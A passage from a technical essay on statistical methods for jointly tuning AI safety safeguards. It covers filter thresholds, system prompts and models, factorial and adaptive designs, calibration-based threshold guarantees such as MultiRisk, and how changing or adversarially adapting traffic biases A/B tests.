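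An adaptive search that changes one setting at a time does better than a main-effects analysis when interactions are strong, even though textbooks criticise the one-at-a-time method for missing interactions. The search tests each change with the settings it has already accepted in place. When an interaction is large, the last change therefore gets the level that works well with the others, even though nobody has estimated the interaction. A main-effects analysis picks levels that work well on average, but these may work badly together. Frey (2008), in *Adaptive One Factor at a Time Experiments*, reports that the adaptive method has a high probability of exploiting two-factor interactions, especially large ones. In four later case studies on making products less sensitive to outside variation, *An Adaptive One-Factor-at-a-Time Method for Robust Parameter Design* (2008) found that a version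 of the method achieved more than 80% of the possible improvement on average.

Frey and colleagues also note that most of the improvement comes in the first half of the search, so a project that loses its budget midway keeps most of the benefit. A manager can also abandon an unpromising search early and use the remaining runs elsewhere.

In these simulations, the alternative to changing one setting at a time was a small design that can estimate only main effects. A full factorial design tests every combination, so without noise it always finds the best one. The results therefore apply best to safeguards such as refusal training, where each additional combination takes a lot of resources to test. Thresholds and prompts take far fewer resources to combine. A team with three such settings, each with two levels, can usually assign users to all eight combinations, and estimating all three main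 effects would take no more users than estimating one.

The random starting points also favour one-at-a-time search. In the example with scores of 70, 64, 66 and 80, four starting points and two orders give eight possible searches, and half of them end at 80. A team whose product starts at 70 always stays there. Live products tend to be in that position because earlier tuning has already made the single changes that help. Sudarsanam and Frey (2011) propose running several searches from different starting points and combining their conclusions. That would help, but on a live product it means giving some users a combination the team expects to be worse.

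A one-at-a-time search also can't put its runs in random order, so trends over time can bias its results. Frey and colleagues list this among the standard objections to the method. If a team tests a threshold one week and a prompt the next, any difference between the second result and the best result so far may only reflect a change in traffic. Running a concurrent control with each step removes that bias from the individual comparison, but an earlier decision can still go out of date.

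### How common strong interactions are

The choice between methods depends partly on how strong the interactions are, which a team usually has to guess beforehand. In Frey and colleagues' collection from physical engineering, interactions accounted for at most a quarter of the variation in 35 of the 66 outcomes, between a quarter and a half in 10, and more than half in 21. These shares are probably too high, because the calculation counted any noise left in the published averages as interaction. Li (2006), in *System Regularities in Design of Experiments and Their Application*, analysed a larger set of 113 published data sets to measure such patterns among main effects and interactions, on the grounds that efficient planning depends on them.

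The same system can look nearly additive by one measure and highly interactive by another. In an experiment on the manufacture of light bulbs, interactions made up 3% of the variation in average bulb life and 87% of the variation in how much life differed between bulbs. (Spread is hard to estimate from a few bulbs, so some of that 87% may be noise.)

The hypothetical safeguards behave similarly. The interaction between threshold and prompt accounts for 15% of the variation in the daily leak counts (60, 28, 15 and 12) and 33% of the variation in the totals that also include false refusals. In the example where the search got stuck, it accounts for 66%. A team that judges its interactions from leaks alone could therefore pick the wrong row of the table, because the decision depends on both kinds of error.

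### The cost of measuring an interaction

A factorial design gives precise main effects at no extra cost, but interactions need far more data. With two settings, the N users fall into four cells of N/4. The interaction is a difference of differences, so its estimate combines the noise of all four cell averages:

variance (interaction) = 4 × σ²/(N/4) = 16σ²/N

That is four times the variance of a main effect, or twice the standard error. Gelman (2023) adds in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* that a typical interaction may be about half the size of the main effect. The ratio of effect to standard error is then a quarter as large. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, the experiment needs 4² = 16 times as many people to detect the interaction equally reliably.

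A test with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half as large with the same sample size. A team that runs an ordinary factorial test and finds no significant interaction has therefore learned little about whether it can safely tune its settings separately. Interactions that do reach statistical significance are systematically overestimated. In Gelman's simulation, the average significant estimate was more than three times the true value.

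The factor of 16 depends on the assumed size of the interaction. If the interaction is as large as the main effect, the factor is 4, and if it is twice as large, the factor is 1. *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* gives sample sizes for a trial with a main effect of 0.3 standard deviations. Detecting an interaction of 0.6 standard deviations takes 664 people, one of 0.3 takes 2,656, and one of 0.15 takes 10,624.

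According to some statistical guidance, a factorial design has equal power for main effects and interactions, a claim that *most multifactor interventions have interactions* (2020) calls a myth in the making. The disagreement comes from how analysts code the settings. If they code the two levels as −1 and +1, the regression coefficient for a main effect is half the actual effect, while the coefficient for an interaction is a quarter of the difference of differences. The design has equal power for coefficients of equal size, so an interaction must be twice as large as a main effect to be detected with the same power.

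For safeguards, the multiplication rule from the previous section gives a better guess than a general default. Suppose a first change prevents D leaks on its own, and a second change reduces leaks to a fraction p of what they were. If the two effects multiply, the first change prevents only pD leaks once the second is in place. Its main effect is the average, D(1 + p)/2, and the interaction is D(1 − p). The sample needed for the interaction, as a multiple of the sample needed for the first change's main effect, is therefore

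4 × [main effect / interaction]² = [(1 + p)/(1 − p)]²

| Second change reduces leaks to | Sample needed for the interaction |
|---|---|
| 30% of the previous number | 3.4 times |
| 60% | 16 times |
| 90% | 361 times |

Gelman's factor of 16 applies when the second change removes 40% of leaks. Interactions between two powerful safeguards are much easier to detect. An interaction with a minor prompt edit is practically impossible to detect, but it is also small relative to the first change's effect, and missing it usually does less harm. It therefore makes sense to use the available traffic to test combinations of large changes.

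A team that only has to choose a combination may not need to establish the interaction. It can compare two of the four cells, and the estimated difference has a variance of 8σ²/N, half that of the interaction estimate. The team can also accept a higher false-positive rate. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* describes a trial of seven components of therapy for depression in which the researchers accepted a rate of 10% instead of the usual 5%, because they did not want to discard a component that might work. For a new safeguard, the right rate depends on whether adopting a useless one would do more damage than rejecting a good one.

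The least expensive option is to test the changes as a package, giving half of the users the current system and half the version with both changes. This would have taken the stuck team from 70 to 80 in a single A/B test. But a package can include a change that isn't worth having. In the leak example, the package's results would look impressive, but they wouldn't show how little the lower threshold adds to the stricter prompt. Measuring that requires at least one more group, with the stricter prompt alone. *Sample size requirements for separating out the effects of combination treatments* warns that, in medicine, the cost of separating the effects of a combination's components may be prohibitive.

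### Leaving interactions out of the analysis

Because interactions are so hard to measure, researchers are tempted to run a factorial experiment and analyse only the main effects. *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments* (Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich, 2025) examined 27 factorial experiments published in the top five economics journals between 2007 and 2017, 19 of which left out the interactions. When Muralidharan and colleagues included them, more than half of the results lost statistical significance.

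An effect that loses significance when the interaction is included may still be real. The analysis with interactions estimates the effect of one treatment when the other is absent, using only half of the participants, so its standard errors are about 40% larger. More fundamentally, the two analyses estimate different effects. Leaving out the interaction gives valid and more precise tests if the interaction is zero. Otherwise, it gives the effect of one treatment averaged over the levels of the other, which many readers will mistake for the effect of adding that treatment to existing conditions.

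The bearings show that a setting's main effect can differ greatly from the effect of changing that setting alone. The main effect of the new heat treatment is 43 units, the average of a 3-unit gain with the standard fit and an 83-unit gain with the modified one. A factory that kept the standard fit and changed only the heat treatment would gain 3 units. The lower threshold's main effect on leaks is misleading in the same way.

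The error depends on how many users have the other change. If a share w of the users in each arm of the threshold test have the stricter prompt, the estimate from an analysis without interactions is the effect under the current prompt plus that share of the interaction:

effect on daily leaks = −32 + 29w

When 10% of users have the stricter prompt during a staged rollout, the estimated effect of the lower threshold is −29.1 leaks a day, close to its true effect in the current product. At 50%, the estimate is −17.5. Once everyone has the stricter prompt, the lower threshold prevents only three leaks a day, so a team that relied on the 10% estimate would expect almost ten times the benefit it gets.

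## Theory: methods for choosing several settings jointly

Each additional two-level setting doubles the number of combinations in a full factorial test, so four settings make 16 combinations and eight make 256. The larger test doesn't need more users to estimate main effects, but someone has to build and check every combination before any user sees it. Statisticians and engineers have found methods for choosing settings jointly from fewer combinations, some of which need no live trials.

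### Testing half of the combinations

Suppose a team is considering four changes: a lower threshold for the input filter (A), a stricter system prompt (B), a lower threshold for the output filter (C) and a newly trained model (D). A fractional factorial design tests a chosen subset of the 16 combinations. For a half-fraction, the team lists the eight combinations of A, B and C, writing − for the old level and + for the new one, and gives D the product of the other three signs in each.

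| Combination | A | B | C | D = ABC | A × B | C × D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − | − | + | + |
| 2 | + | − | − | + | − | − |
| 3 | − | + | − | + | − | − |
| 4 | + | + | − | − | + | + |
| 5 | − | − | + | + | + | + |
| 6 | + | − | + | − | − | − |
| 7 | − | + | + | − | − | − |
| 8 | + | + | + | + | + | + |

Combination 1 is the current system, so the design has a concurrent control built in, and combination 8 is the full package of changes.

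The team estimates the interaction between A and B by comparing the rows with a plus in the A × B column to the rows with a minus. The C × D column is identical, so the result is the sum of the two interactions. Statisticians call this complete confounding. *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) explains that such an effect may come from either source or from a mixture of both. The same happens with A × C and B × D, and with A × D and B × C. Each main effect is confounded only with the three-way interaction of the other settings, which experimenters usually hope is small.

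For safeguards, we can work out roughly how small. Suppose the current system has 60 leaks a day and each of the four changes independently halves them. Over all 16 combinations, the main effect of A is −12.7 leaks a day, and the half-fraction gives −14.1, which is close enough for most decisions. Each two-way interaction is 8.4 leaks, but the half-fraction gives 16.9 for every pair. (Analysing the logarithm of the leaks would remove both errors in this example, because the effects multiply.)

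The engineering statistics handbook from NIST, the US standards institute, describes two ways to separate the pairs with follow-up runs. One is to run the other eight combinations, in which D has the opposite sign. The same comparison then gives the AB interaction minus the CD interaction, instead of their sum. If the first half gave 17 and the second gives 15, AB is 16 and CD is 1.

The other option needs only four more combinations. The team takes the four rows with the old input threshold and switches that threshold to its new level. With 12 combinations, it can estimate all of A's interactions separately from those of the other pairs. If the first eight suggest that the new threshold does harm, the team can instead switch the other four rows back to the old level, so that no additional users get the worse setting. The estimates are less precise than 12 combinations would normally allow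 because they are correlated. Since the follow-up takes place later than the first test, NIST's analysis includes a term for the batch. This term accounts for a general rise or fall in leaks between the two periods, but it can't correct for a change in the effects themselves.

Smaller fractions are riskier. Rocke describes a floor-wax experiment that tested five ingredients, which have 32 combinations, in eight runs by setting the fourth ingredient according to the interaction between the second and third. In a safeguard test built that way, any interaction between the stricter prompt and the output filter would look like an effect of the new model. Larger fractions avoid this. NIST gives a design with 48 combinations that estimates the main effects of eight settings and all 28 of their two-way interactions.

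### Small changes in a running plant

Factories faced a similar problem long before AI companies did. An ordinary designed experiment varies settings widely, which may produce unsellable goods if done during production. Box (1957), in *Evolutionary Operation*, proposed that plant staff experiment during normal production, so that the process would yield both the product and information about how to improve it. A later textbook chapter, also called *Evolutionary Operation*, explains that staff keep the changes very small to avoid disrupting production.

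A team could apply this to the thresholds of its two filters. If they are currently 0.70 and 0.60, the team tests the four combinations of 0.69 or 0.71 with 0.59 or 0.61, alongside the current settings. It repeats this cycle of five settings until it can tell which direction is better, then makes the best combination the new centre and starts again. Varying both thresholds together also lets the team estimate how they interact near the current settings.

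Bender, Douglass and Kramer, in *Evolutionary Operations*, advise plants to study only one or two variables at a time and to display the results on a board where staff can follow them. Rutten (2015), in *Methods For Online Sequential Process Improvement*, found in simulations that the method was attractive for noisy processes and for those with more than three settings. He also found that fractional designs greatly reduced the number of measurements it needed, and he used the method to cut the energy use of a badminton-playing robot by 5%.

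Live safeguards resemble a plant in that the product can't stop for an experiment, extreme settings are unacceptable, measurements are noisy, and conditions drift. The method's weakness is that small changes have small effects, which are hard to detect when leaks are rare. In the earlier example, lowering the input threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 cut daily leaks from 60 to 28. A team that splits its traffic evenly between those two thresholds and can count every leak needs less than two days for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Lowering the threshold from 0.71 to 0.69, a step one-tenth as large, might prevent about three leaks a day, which would take about six months to detect. But the same small step might block 150 more harmless requests a day, which the team could detect within a day or two.

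The evidence against a stricter setting would therefore arrive long before the evidence for it, and a team acting on results as they came in would keep loosening its filters. Rutten recommends low statistical power for processes that change over time, which means changing settings on weak evidence. A factory that takes a wrong step loses a little yield and can correct it in the next cycle, but a team with a slightly worse leak rate might not notice for months. The team also can't scrap a harmful answer before delivery the way a factory can scrap a defective part. Only thresholds can be changed in small steps, since one new sentence in a system prompt may alter thousands of replies.

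Even small changes can exceed a limit. Engineers often convert a limit into a penalty on the result, but *Constraint back-offs for safe, sufficient excitation* (2015) points out that such methods can guarantee at most that the final settings stay within the limit, so earlier trials may exceed it. The paper describes a version of Box's method that keeps the trial settings within the limits too.

### Searching with a model of the response

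A team that can risk larger steps can use Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to predict how untested settings will perform. *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments* (Letham, Karrer and colleagues, 2017) adapts the method to live experiments at Facebook, where measurements are noisy and improving one metric often makes another worse.

The method fits a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model that gives every possible combination of settings a predicted result and a margin of error. The margin is narrow near combinations that the team has tested and wide far from them. A second model does the same for each constraint. For a team that wants to minimise false refusals while keeping leaks below a limit, the value of testing a combination x is

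expected improvement × probability that x respects the limit

Here the improvement is how many fewer false refusals x produces than the best acceptable combination so far, or zero if x doesn't produce fewer.

Suppose the best acceptable combination causes 1,500 false refusals a day. The model predicts 1,450 for candidate X, with a standard deviation of 20 and a 95% chance of meeting the leak limit. It predicts 1,500 for candidate Y, with a standard deviation of 200 and a 70% chance of meeting the limit. The expected improvement is 50 for X and 80 for Y, because Y could be much better than predicted. Multiplying each improvement by the chance of meeting the limit gives 48 for X and 56 for Y, so the team should test Y. If Y's chance were only 50%, the team should test X.

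This calculation assumes that the team knows how good its best combination is and whether it meets the limit, but a noisy experiment leaves both uncertain. Letham and colleagues therefore draw many sets of plausible true values for the combinations tested so far, calculate the expected improvement for each set, and average the results. To fill a batch, they choose combinations one at a time, treating the future results of those already chosen as additional unknowns. In simulations, this approach found better settings than two widely used programs on three of four problems and tied with one of them on the fourth.

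In the first reported field use, engineers tuned six parameters of the system that selects content for a ranking model. They wanted to raise one metric without letting another fall below a minimum. They tested 31 combinations spread over the whole range, then used the method to choose three more. One of those three met the constraint and did significantly better than both the existing settings and the first 31 combinations. A full factorial design with only two levels of each parameter would have required 64 combinations.

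In the second experiment, the engineers tuned seven compiler settings to reduce processor time without increasing peak memory. They tested 30 initial combinations, then 70 chosen by the method. The best combination was the 83rd. The median probability of meeting the memory limit rose from 77% in the first group to 89% in the second. Letham and colleagues report both sets of results relative to the largest effect they observed, so the absolute gains are unknown.

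The compiler trials ran on isolated machines with a replay of user traffic, so a combination that used too much memory harmed nobody, but a live test of safeguards could harm people. The formula counts a combination that breaks the leak limit as no improvement, but it doesn't count the leaks as harm, and it would select candidate Y despite a 30% chance of breaking the limit. The initial spread of combinations needs even more care because the team picks it before it has any model. However, requiring near-certainty that a combination meets the limits can make the search ineffective. One of the rival programs accepted a tested combination as its current best only if it was 99% likely to meet each constraint. In the noisy simulations it often found none, and then it ignored the objective and looked only for combinations that would meet the constraints.

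Letham and colleagues also note that the method isn't useful for discrete choices, because it never tests the same combination twice. It can therefore tune thresholds but not choose between two system prompts or two trained models.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

Some methods avoid live trials by choosing thresholds from a calibration set, a collection of requests with known filter scores and correct labels. A team can try every combination of thresholds on this set and pick the best one that meets the limits, but with enough combinations, some will meet the limits by luck.

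*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats each combination of settings as a separate statistical test. The team assumes that a combination breaks a limit and keeps that combination only if the calibration data make the assumption implausible. It corrects for the number of tests and can then choose any combination that remains. The chosen combination meets every limit with a probability set in advance, such as 90%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that such guarantees hold regardless of how good the model is or how the data are distributed.

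The correction can make the test much stricter. Suppose at most 6% of harmful requests may leak, and the calibration set has 500 harmful requests. A team that tests a single combination can accept it if at most 22 of the 500 leak. With ten possible thresholds for each of three filters, there are 1,000 combinations, and the simplest correction divides the permitted error rate by 1,000. A combination then passes only if at most 11 requests leak. Many combinations that meet the 6% limit would fail this test, and the team might have to adopt thresholds that block far more harmless requests.

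*MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) avoids this correction for filters in a fixed order. The first score to exceed its threshold determines the action, such as a refusal or a warning. If none does, the user gets the original reply. Every action has a cost, and the team sets a budget for the average cost of each filter's actions. Within these budgets, the method aims to minimise the cost of the replies that pass all the filters. For example, suppose that passing a harmful reply costs 1 and passing any other reply costs 0, while refusing a harmless request costs 1 and refusing a harmful one costs 0. The method then minimises leaks within a false-refusal budget for each filter.

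The problem is much simpler because the filters run in order. Lowering the first threshold stops more replies and leaves fewer for the second filter to act on, which frees some of the second filter's budget. The best first threshold is therefore the strictest one within the first filter's budget. The same reasoning applies to each later filter in turn. This is a dynamic programme, which solves a problem in stages and uses the result of each stage in the next.

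For example, a team might have 1,000 calibration requests and budgets of 5% for the first filter and 3% for the second, with each action counting as 1 toward a filter's budget. The team sets the first threshold just below the 50 highest scores, removes those 50 requests, and sets the second threshold just below the 30 highest scores among the other 950. If it had used all 1,000 requests to set the second threshold, the first filter would already stop some of those 30. If it stopped 12, the second filter would act on only 18 and leave two fifths of its budget unused.

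This simple version can exceed its budgets on new requests, especially when the calibration set is small and some costs are rare but large. Joshi and colleagues constructed an example with 20 calibration requests and two filters, each with a budget of 0.23. The second filter's action costs 90 in 1% of cases, and most sets of 20 requests contain no such case. The simple version's average cost was 0.24 for the first filter and 0.67 for the second, almost three times the budget.

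The full method adds an imaginary request with the highest possible cost to the calibration set. In the example with 1,000 requests, this reduces the number of actions from 50 to 49 for the first filter and from 30 to 29 for the second. When costs vary, the method also sets each later threshold as if the earlier filters were slightly more lenient than they are, because more lenient filters would send more requests to the later ones. In the example with 20 requests, the full method's average cost was 0.09 for the first filter and zero for the second. The second filter's cost was zero because it never acted, which respects the budget but lets through everything the filter might have stopped.

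The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration requests and the next live request are equally likely to have arrived in any order. Independent requests from an unchanging source satisfy this assumption, but it fails if a new kind of attack appears after the calibration requests were collected. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so a particular set may still produce thresholds that exceed a budget.

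Joshi and colleagues tested the method on replies from a small language model, using 500 requests for calibration and 500 for testing. The first score measured content about violent crime, weapons and self-harm, the second measured content about non-violent crime, defamation and privacy, and the third was perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model was about its own words. The system gave the same refusal whenever any score exceeded its threshold. A separate model rated the helpfulness of each reply or refusal, and less helpful ones had a higher cost. The researchers varied each budget in turn from 10% to 50% of the highest cost in the calibration data and averaged the results over ten random splits. Both versions of MultiRisk kept all three costs close to their budgets and achieved a better objective than three variants of Learn then Test.

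Part of that advantage comes from how the researchers made the two guarantees comparable. Learn then Test is guaranteed to meet the limits with high probability, not just on average, so they gave it tighter budgets. By their formula, a budget of 10% of the maximum cost becomes 5.3% if Learn then Test may fail 5% of the time. The experiment shows that the method controls the cost of refusals, but it didn't measure how many harmful replies still reached users.

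MultiRisk sets thresholds one after another, but unlike in one-at-a-time tuning, the team never has to revisit an earlier choice. Each later filter acts only on what the earlier ones let through, so its threshold can't affect how they perform. All the thresholds also come from the same calibration set, so traffic can't change between decisions. A team that tunes a threshold in March and a prompt in May has neither advantage. Even with MultiRisk, the team might have to revisit earlier choices if a filter added instructions to the system prompt, because the replies and their scores would then depend on that filter's threshold. A new prompt or a newly trained model also requires new replies and scores.

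MultiRisk finds the best thresholds for the budgets it is given, so engineers must also choose the budgets. In the example, the two filters together act on 8% of requests, split into 5% and 3%, but a split of 2% and 6% might stop more harmful requests. To find the best budgets, engineers can run the calculation for several splits and compare the results, much as engineers improved on face detectors that gave every stage the same error target.

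### Choosing a method

| Method | Number of settings | Data needed | Safety of trial settings | Ease of explaining the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractional factorial | 4 in 8 combinations, or 8 in 48 | As many users as a full factorial test | The team must check every combination beforehand | Easy for main effects, harder for confounded interactions |
| Evolutionary operation | Usually 1 or 2, more with fractional designs | Many repetitions, because the effects are small | High, since all settings are close to the current ones | Very easy |
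| Constrained Bayesian optimisation | 6 and 7 in the reported uses, numerical only | 34 and 100 combinations in those uses | Some trials may break the limits | Hard, because the choice depends on a statistical model |
| Learn then Test | Any list of combinations, but long lists need more data | Labelled calibration set | No live trials | Fairly easy: the combination passed a strict test |
| MultiRisk | One threshold per filter, in a fixed order | Scored calibration set, 500 requests in the experiment | No live trials | Easy: each filter has a budget |

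A method is more useful in practice if its results are easy to explain. Letham and colleagues observe that teams often prefer to pick the final combination themselves, after looking at the trade-offs and the uncertainty, when the choice will have lasting effects. With safeguards, someone may also have to justify the choice to a regulator or to a customer whose requests the system blocked.

None of these methods handles thresholds, prompts and trained models equally well, but a team can combine the methods. To compare two system prompts, the team can generate replies to the same calibration requests under each prompt, choose the best thresholds for each, and then run an A/B test between the two complete systems. With this approach, the earlier team whose score was stuck at 70 would test the new prompt together with the higher threshold and reach 80, provided that its calibration requests resembled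 its live traffic.

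## Theory: comparisons when traffic changes over time

A calibration set shows how a threshold would have handled the requests that arrived while the team was collecting the set, and an A/B test shows how the threshold handled requests during the test. Teams use both to make decisions about later traffic, which may include different users, topics and attacks.

The simplest way to judge a change is to compare the weeks before and after it. Suppose a team loosens a threshold at the end of week one to reduce false refusals.

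| | Harmful requests | Leak rate | Leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1, old threshold | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Week 2, looser threshold | 700 | 25% | 175 |

The looser threshold caused 35 extra leaks in week two, when the old threshold would have leaked only 140 requests. It looks safer because leaks still fell by 25 from the week before.

Comparing leak rates would avoid this error, but the team rarely knows how many harmful requests arrived, because counting them would require recognising the ones its safeguards missed. Rates can also mislead when the attacks themselves change. If week two's attacks were cruder, the looser threshold might leak only 15% of them, which looks better than 20% even if the old threshold would have leaked 12%.

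A concurrent control solves both problems. In week two, the team keeps a random half of its users on the old threshold. Each half sends about 350 harmful requests. The old threshold leaks about 70 and the looser one about 88. The team doesn't need to know the 350, because random assignment gives both halves the same expected number of harmful requests.

The gap between 70 and 88 is only about 1.4 standard errors, so it could still be due to chance. The team would need roughly four weeks to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size, and the traffic may change again during that time.

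### Why traffic changes

Most of the evidence on changing traffic comes from search, video and social media, and AI assistants may differ. *Estimation of Treatment Effects Under Nonstationarity via the Truncated Policy Gradient Estimator*, a 2025 paper on A/B tests in changing systems, lists evolving preferences, seasonal trends and viral events as causes of change. A week-long test covers the difference between weekdays and weekends, but no standard length covers a news event.

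Users also react differently once a change is no longer new. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, most of whom agreed that the size of an effect often shifts after the first few days. At Pinterest, a new badge raised daily use by 7% at first and by 2.5% later. Effects reverse direction less often. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months.

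Changes to content quality are an exception. Facebook switched off some of its quality rules, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. When Facebook began filtering out irrelevant notifications, users spent less time on the site at first and more after a year. Safeguards resemble these changes more than a new badge, so the Netflix figure may be too optimistic for them. A stricter filter could reduce a product's activity somewhat in the first month and still keep more users over a year.

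Before a test ends, a team can check whether an effect is growing or fading. *Testing for trends in online experiments* (Haulk, Richardson and Soriano, 2026) describes YouTube's method, which fits a straight line to the daily effects. Ordinary error formulas fail because the errors on successive days are related. In 1,000 trial runs with no real change, a region meant to contain the true starting effect and trend 95% of the time did so only 55% of the time. YouTube instead estimates the error by recalculating the line with one group of users left out at a time, which raised the figure to 95%.

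The company itself causes other shifts. A new model version changes which harmful requests the output filter has to catch. A new policy changes what reviewers count as harmful, so the number of leaks can jump even if users behave as before. Such changes can happen partway through an experiment, as Meta's emergency measures did around the 2020 US election. They can also overlap, as product changes at Anthropic have.

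### Traffic that responds to the safeguard

Attackers change their requests in response to the safeguards. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies systems whose decisions alter the data they see next. For example, if a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default, it charges more interest, which makes default more likely. People who adjust their behaviour to get past a classifier are a special case of this.

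In their notation, θ is a setting and D(θ) is the traffic that results from using it. A setting is optimal if it has the lowest loss when each setting is evaluated on the traffic it produces. It is stable if no other setting has a lower loss on the traffic that this one produces. A team that keeps retuning to current traffic can find a stable setting that is far from optimal.

Suppose a product receives 1,000 harmful requests a day, some of them disguised. A lenient threshold passes 4% of the undisguised requests and 20% of the disguised ones, and it blocks 500 harmless requests a day. A strict threshold passes 1% and 15%, and it blocks 2,000. Disguised requests make up 20% of harmful requests under the lenient threshold. That share rises to 60% under the strict one, because attackers find that undisguised requests get through less often. In the overall comparison, each harmful request that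 passes counts as much as 100 blocked harmless requests.

| | Leaks, lenient | Leaks, strict | Total cost, lenient | Total cost, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic adapted to the lenient threshold | 72 | 38 | 7,700 | 5,800 |
| Traffic adapted to the strict threshold | 136 | 94 | 14,100 | 11,400 |

A replay of logged traffic predicts that switching from the lenient threshold to the strict one will reduce leaks from 72 to 38. After the switch, attackers adapt and leaks rise to 94. The strict threshold still does better than the lenient one on the new traffic, so the team keeps it when they retest. The strict threshold is therefore stable, but the lenient threshold is optimal because it has fewer leaks when each is measured on the traffic it produces.

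A concurrent control, as in an A/B test, doesn't reveal the problem either. Attackers share their disguises, so both groups of users receive much the same mix of attacks, and the strict threshold does better at any mix. The test measures the difference between the thresholds on shared traffic, but not how the strict threshold changes that traffic. The replay can also underestimate how well the strict threshold will do in use, if attackers give up when plain requests stop working.

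Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable setting if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, shaped like a bowl) and the data depend only weakly on the setting. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Under similar conditions, stable and optimal settings lie close together. In the example, the two are far apart because one threshold change triples the share of disguised requests.

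The theory also assumes that a setting produces the same traffic whenever the team uses it, so it leaves out changes caused by holidays and by attacks that people develop against other products. To find the optimal setting, a team generally has to try settings live and wait for the response. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) cites several families of methods for this search, including some that treat it as a bandit problem, in which an algorithm learns by trying options.

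### Pooling days during a rollout

A concurrent control can also mislead if the share of users with the new version changes during the test. Crook, Frasca and colleagues (2009) warn in *Seven Pitfalls to Avoid when Running Controlled Experiments on the Web* that a gradual rollout makes it easy to pick the wrong winner. A Microsoft presentation (2009) that draws on their work gives a simplified example with a million users a day. The new version goes to 1% of users on Friday and 50% on Saturday. The table shows the share of users who buy something or take another desired action.

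| | Friday | Saturday | Both days pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 20,000 of 990,000 (2.02%) | 5,000 of 500,000 (1.00%) | 25,000 of 1,490,000 (1.68%) |
| New version | 230 of 10,000 (2.30%) | 6,000 of 500,000 (1.20%) | 6,230 of 510,000 (1.22%) |

The new version does better on each day but worse in total, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. This happens because Saturday, a poor day for both versions, supplies 98% of the new version's users but only a third of the current version's. A better filter could look leakier in the same way if its rollout went from 1% on a quiet day to 50% during a wave of attacks.

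The fix is to compare the versions within each day and then average the differences, which statisticians call stratifying by day. The new version is ahead by 0.28 percentage points on Friday and 0.20 on Saturday, or 0.24 on average. This average has a standard error of 0.08, almost entirely because so few people had the new version on Friday. Weighting each day by its precision reduces the standard error to 0.02, but the result is then essentially Saturday's effect. It is a good estimate for both days only if the effect hardly differs between them.

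Clinical trials have the same problem when the share of patients assigned to a drug changes. *Estimands and estimation in trials with time trends* (2026) notes that an analysis may need to adjust for the period even if it uses only concurrent controls. The US FDA's draft guidance, *Master Protocols for Drug and Biological Product Development* (2026), suggests either stratifying by period or weighting patients by the inverse of their chance of getting the treatment they received.

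Analysing only the last stage is simpler, but may not work. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Changing assignment weights with time-based confounders* (2020) points out that frequent users tend to arrive first, so if users keep the version they first received, those who join in the final stage are mostly occasional users. The post simulates two million visitors to a fantasy football site over a week, where the new version suits frequent users and the current one suits occasional users. An experimenter who gives 10% of visitors the new version all week correctly keeps the current one, but one who raises the share to 50% halfway through and pools the data adopts the worse version. A weighted average of the stages corrects the error. An AI product's heaviest users may likewise differ from the rest in what they ask and how often they attack the safeguards.

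### A chain of valid tests

Even if a team analyses every test correctly, the results may not fit together. In March, the team from the earlier example lowers its threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 under the current prompt. It counts each leak as 100 false refusals, and the daily total falls from 6,495 to 4,780. A wave of attacks then ends, and by June harmful requests have dropped to a quarter of their March level. If everything else stays the same, the daily totals are:

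| | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Current prompt | 495 + 1,500 = 1,995 | 1,980 + 700 = 2,680 |
| Stricter prompt | 1,495 + 375 = 1,870 | 2,980 + 300 = 3,280 |

The team now tests the stricter prompt at its current threshold of 0.5. The total rises from 2,680 to 3,280, so the team rejects the prompt. Both A/B tests had concurrent controls and correctly measured the effect of each change when it was tested. But the lower threshold, which reduced the total by 1,715 a day in March, now adds 685, and the rejected prompt would have reduced the total at the old threshold. The team's total stays at 2,680, when the old threshold and the stricter prompt together would give 1,870.

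A factorial run in March would have chosen the stricter prompt with a threshold of 0.7, which is still the best combination in June. That result can also become outdated, but the team can calculate how much the number of harmful requests can change before another combination is better. Let f be the number of harmful requests relative to March. At a threshold of 0.7, the stricter prompt saves 4,500f through fewer leaks and adds 1,000 through false refusals, so it is worth having only if f is above 0.22. With that prompt, the lower threshold saves 300f and adds 1,485, so it is worth using only if f is above 4.95. The March choice therefore remains the best when f is between 0.22 and 4.95.

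This calculation covers a change in the number of attacks but not in their kind. If a new disguise gets past the filter but the model still refuses it, the leak rates in all four cells may change by different amounts, and the team has to measure them again. Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, make the same point about any experiment: an effect measured in December 2025 applies to that month, with its own holidays and weather, but not necessarily to the whole year.

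Larger experiments can make the problem worse because they take longer. If estimating an interaction requires 16 times the sample of a two-week test, a team with a constant volume of traffic has to run the experiment for 32 weeks. The resulting estimate is precise, but it averages the interaction over more than seven months and may not describe any single month well.

### The dispute over old control groups

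A team could try to save time by reusing the control group from an earlier test. Medical researchers have long debated this practice in platform trials, which compare several drugs with one shared control group and let drugs join and leave during the trial. For a drug that joins late, the concurrent controls are patients who could have received it but got the control treatment. The non-concurrent controls enrolled before the drug joined. Including them makes the estimate more precise, but it introduces bias if the patients or their care have changed.

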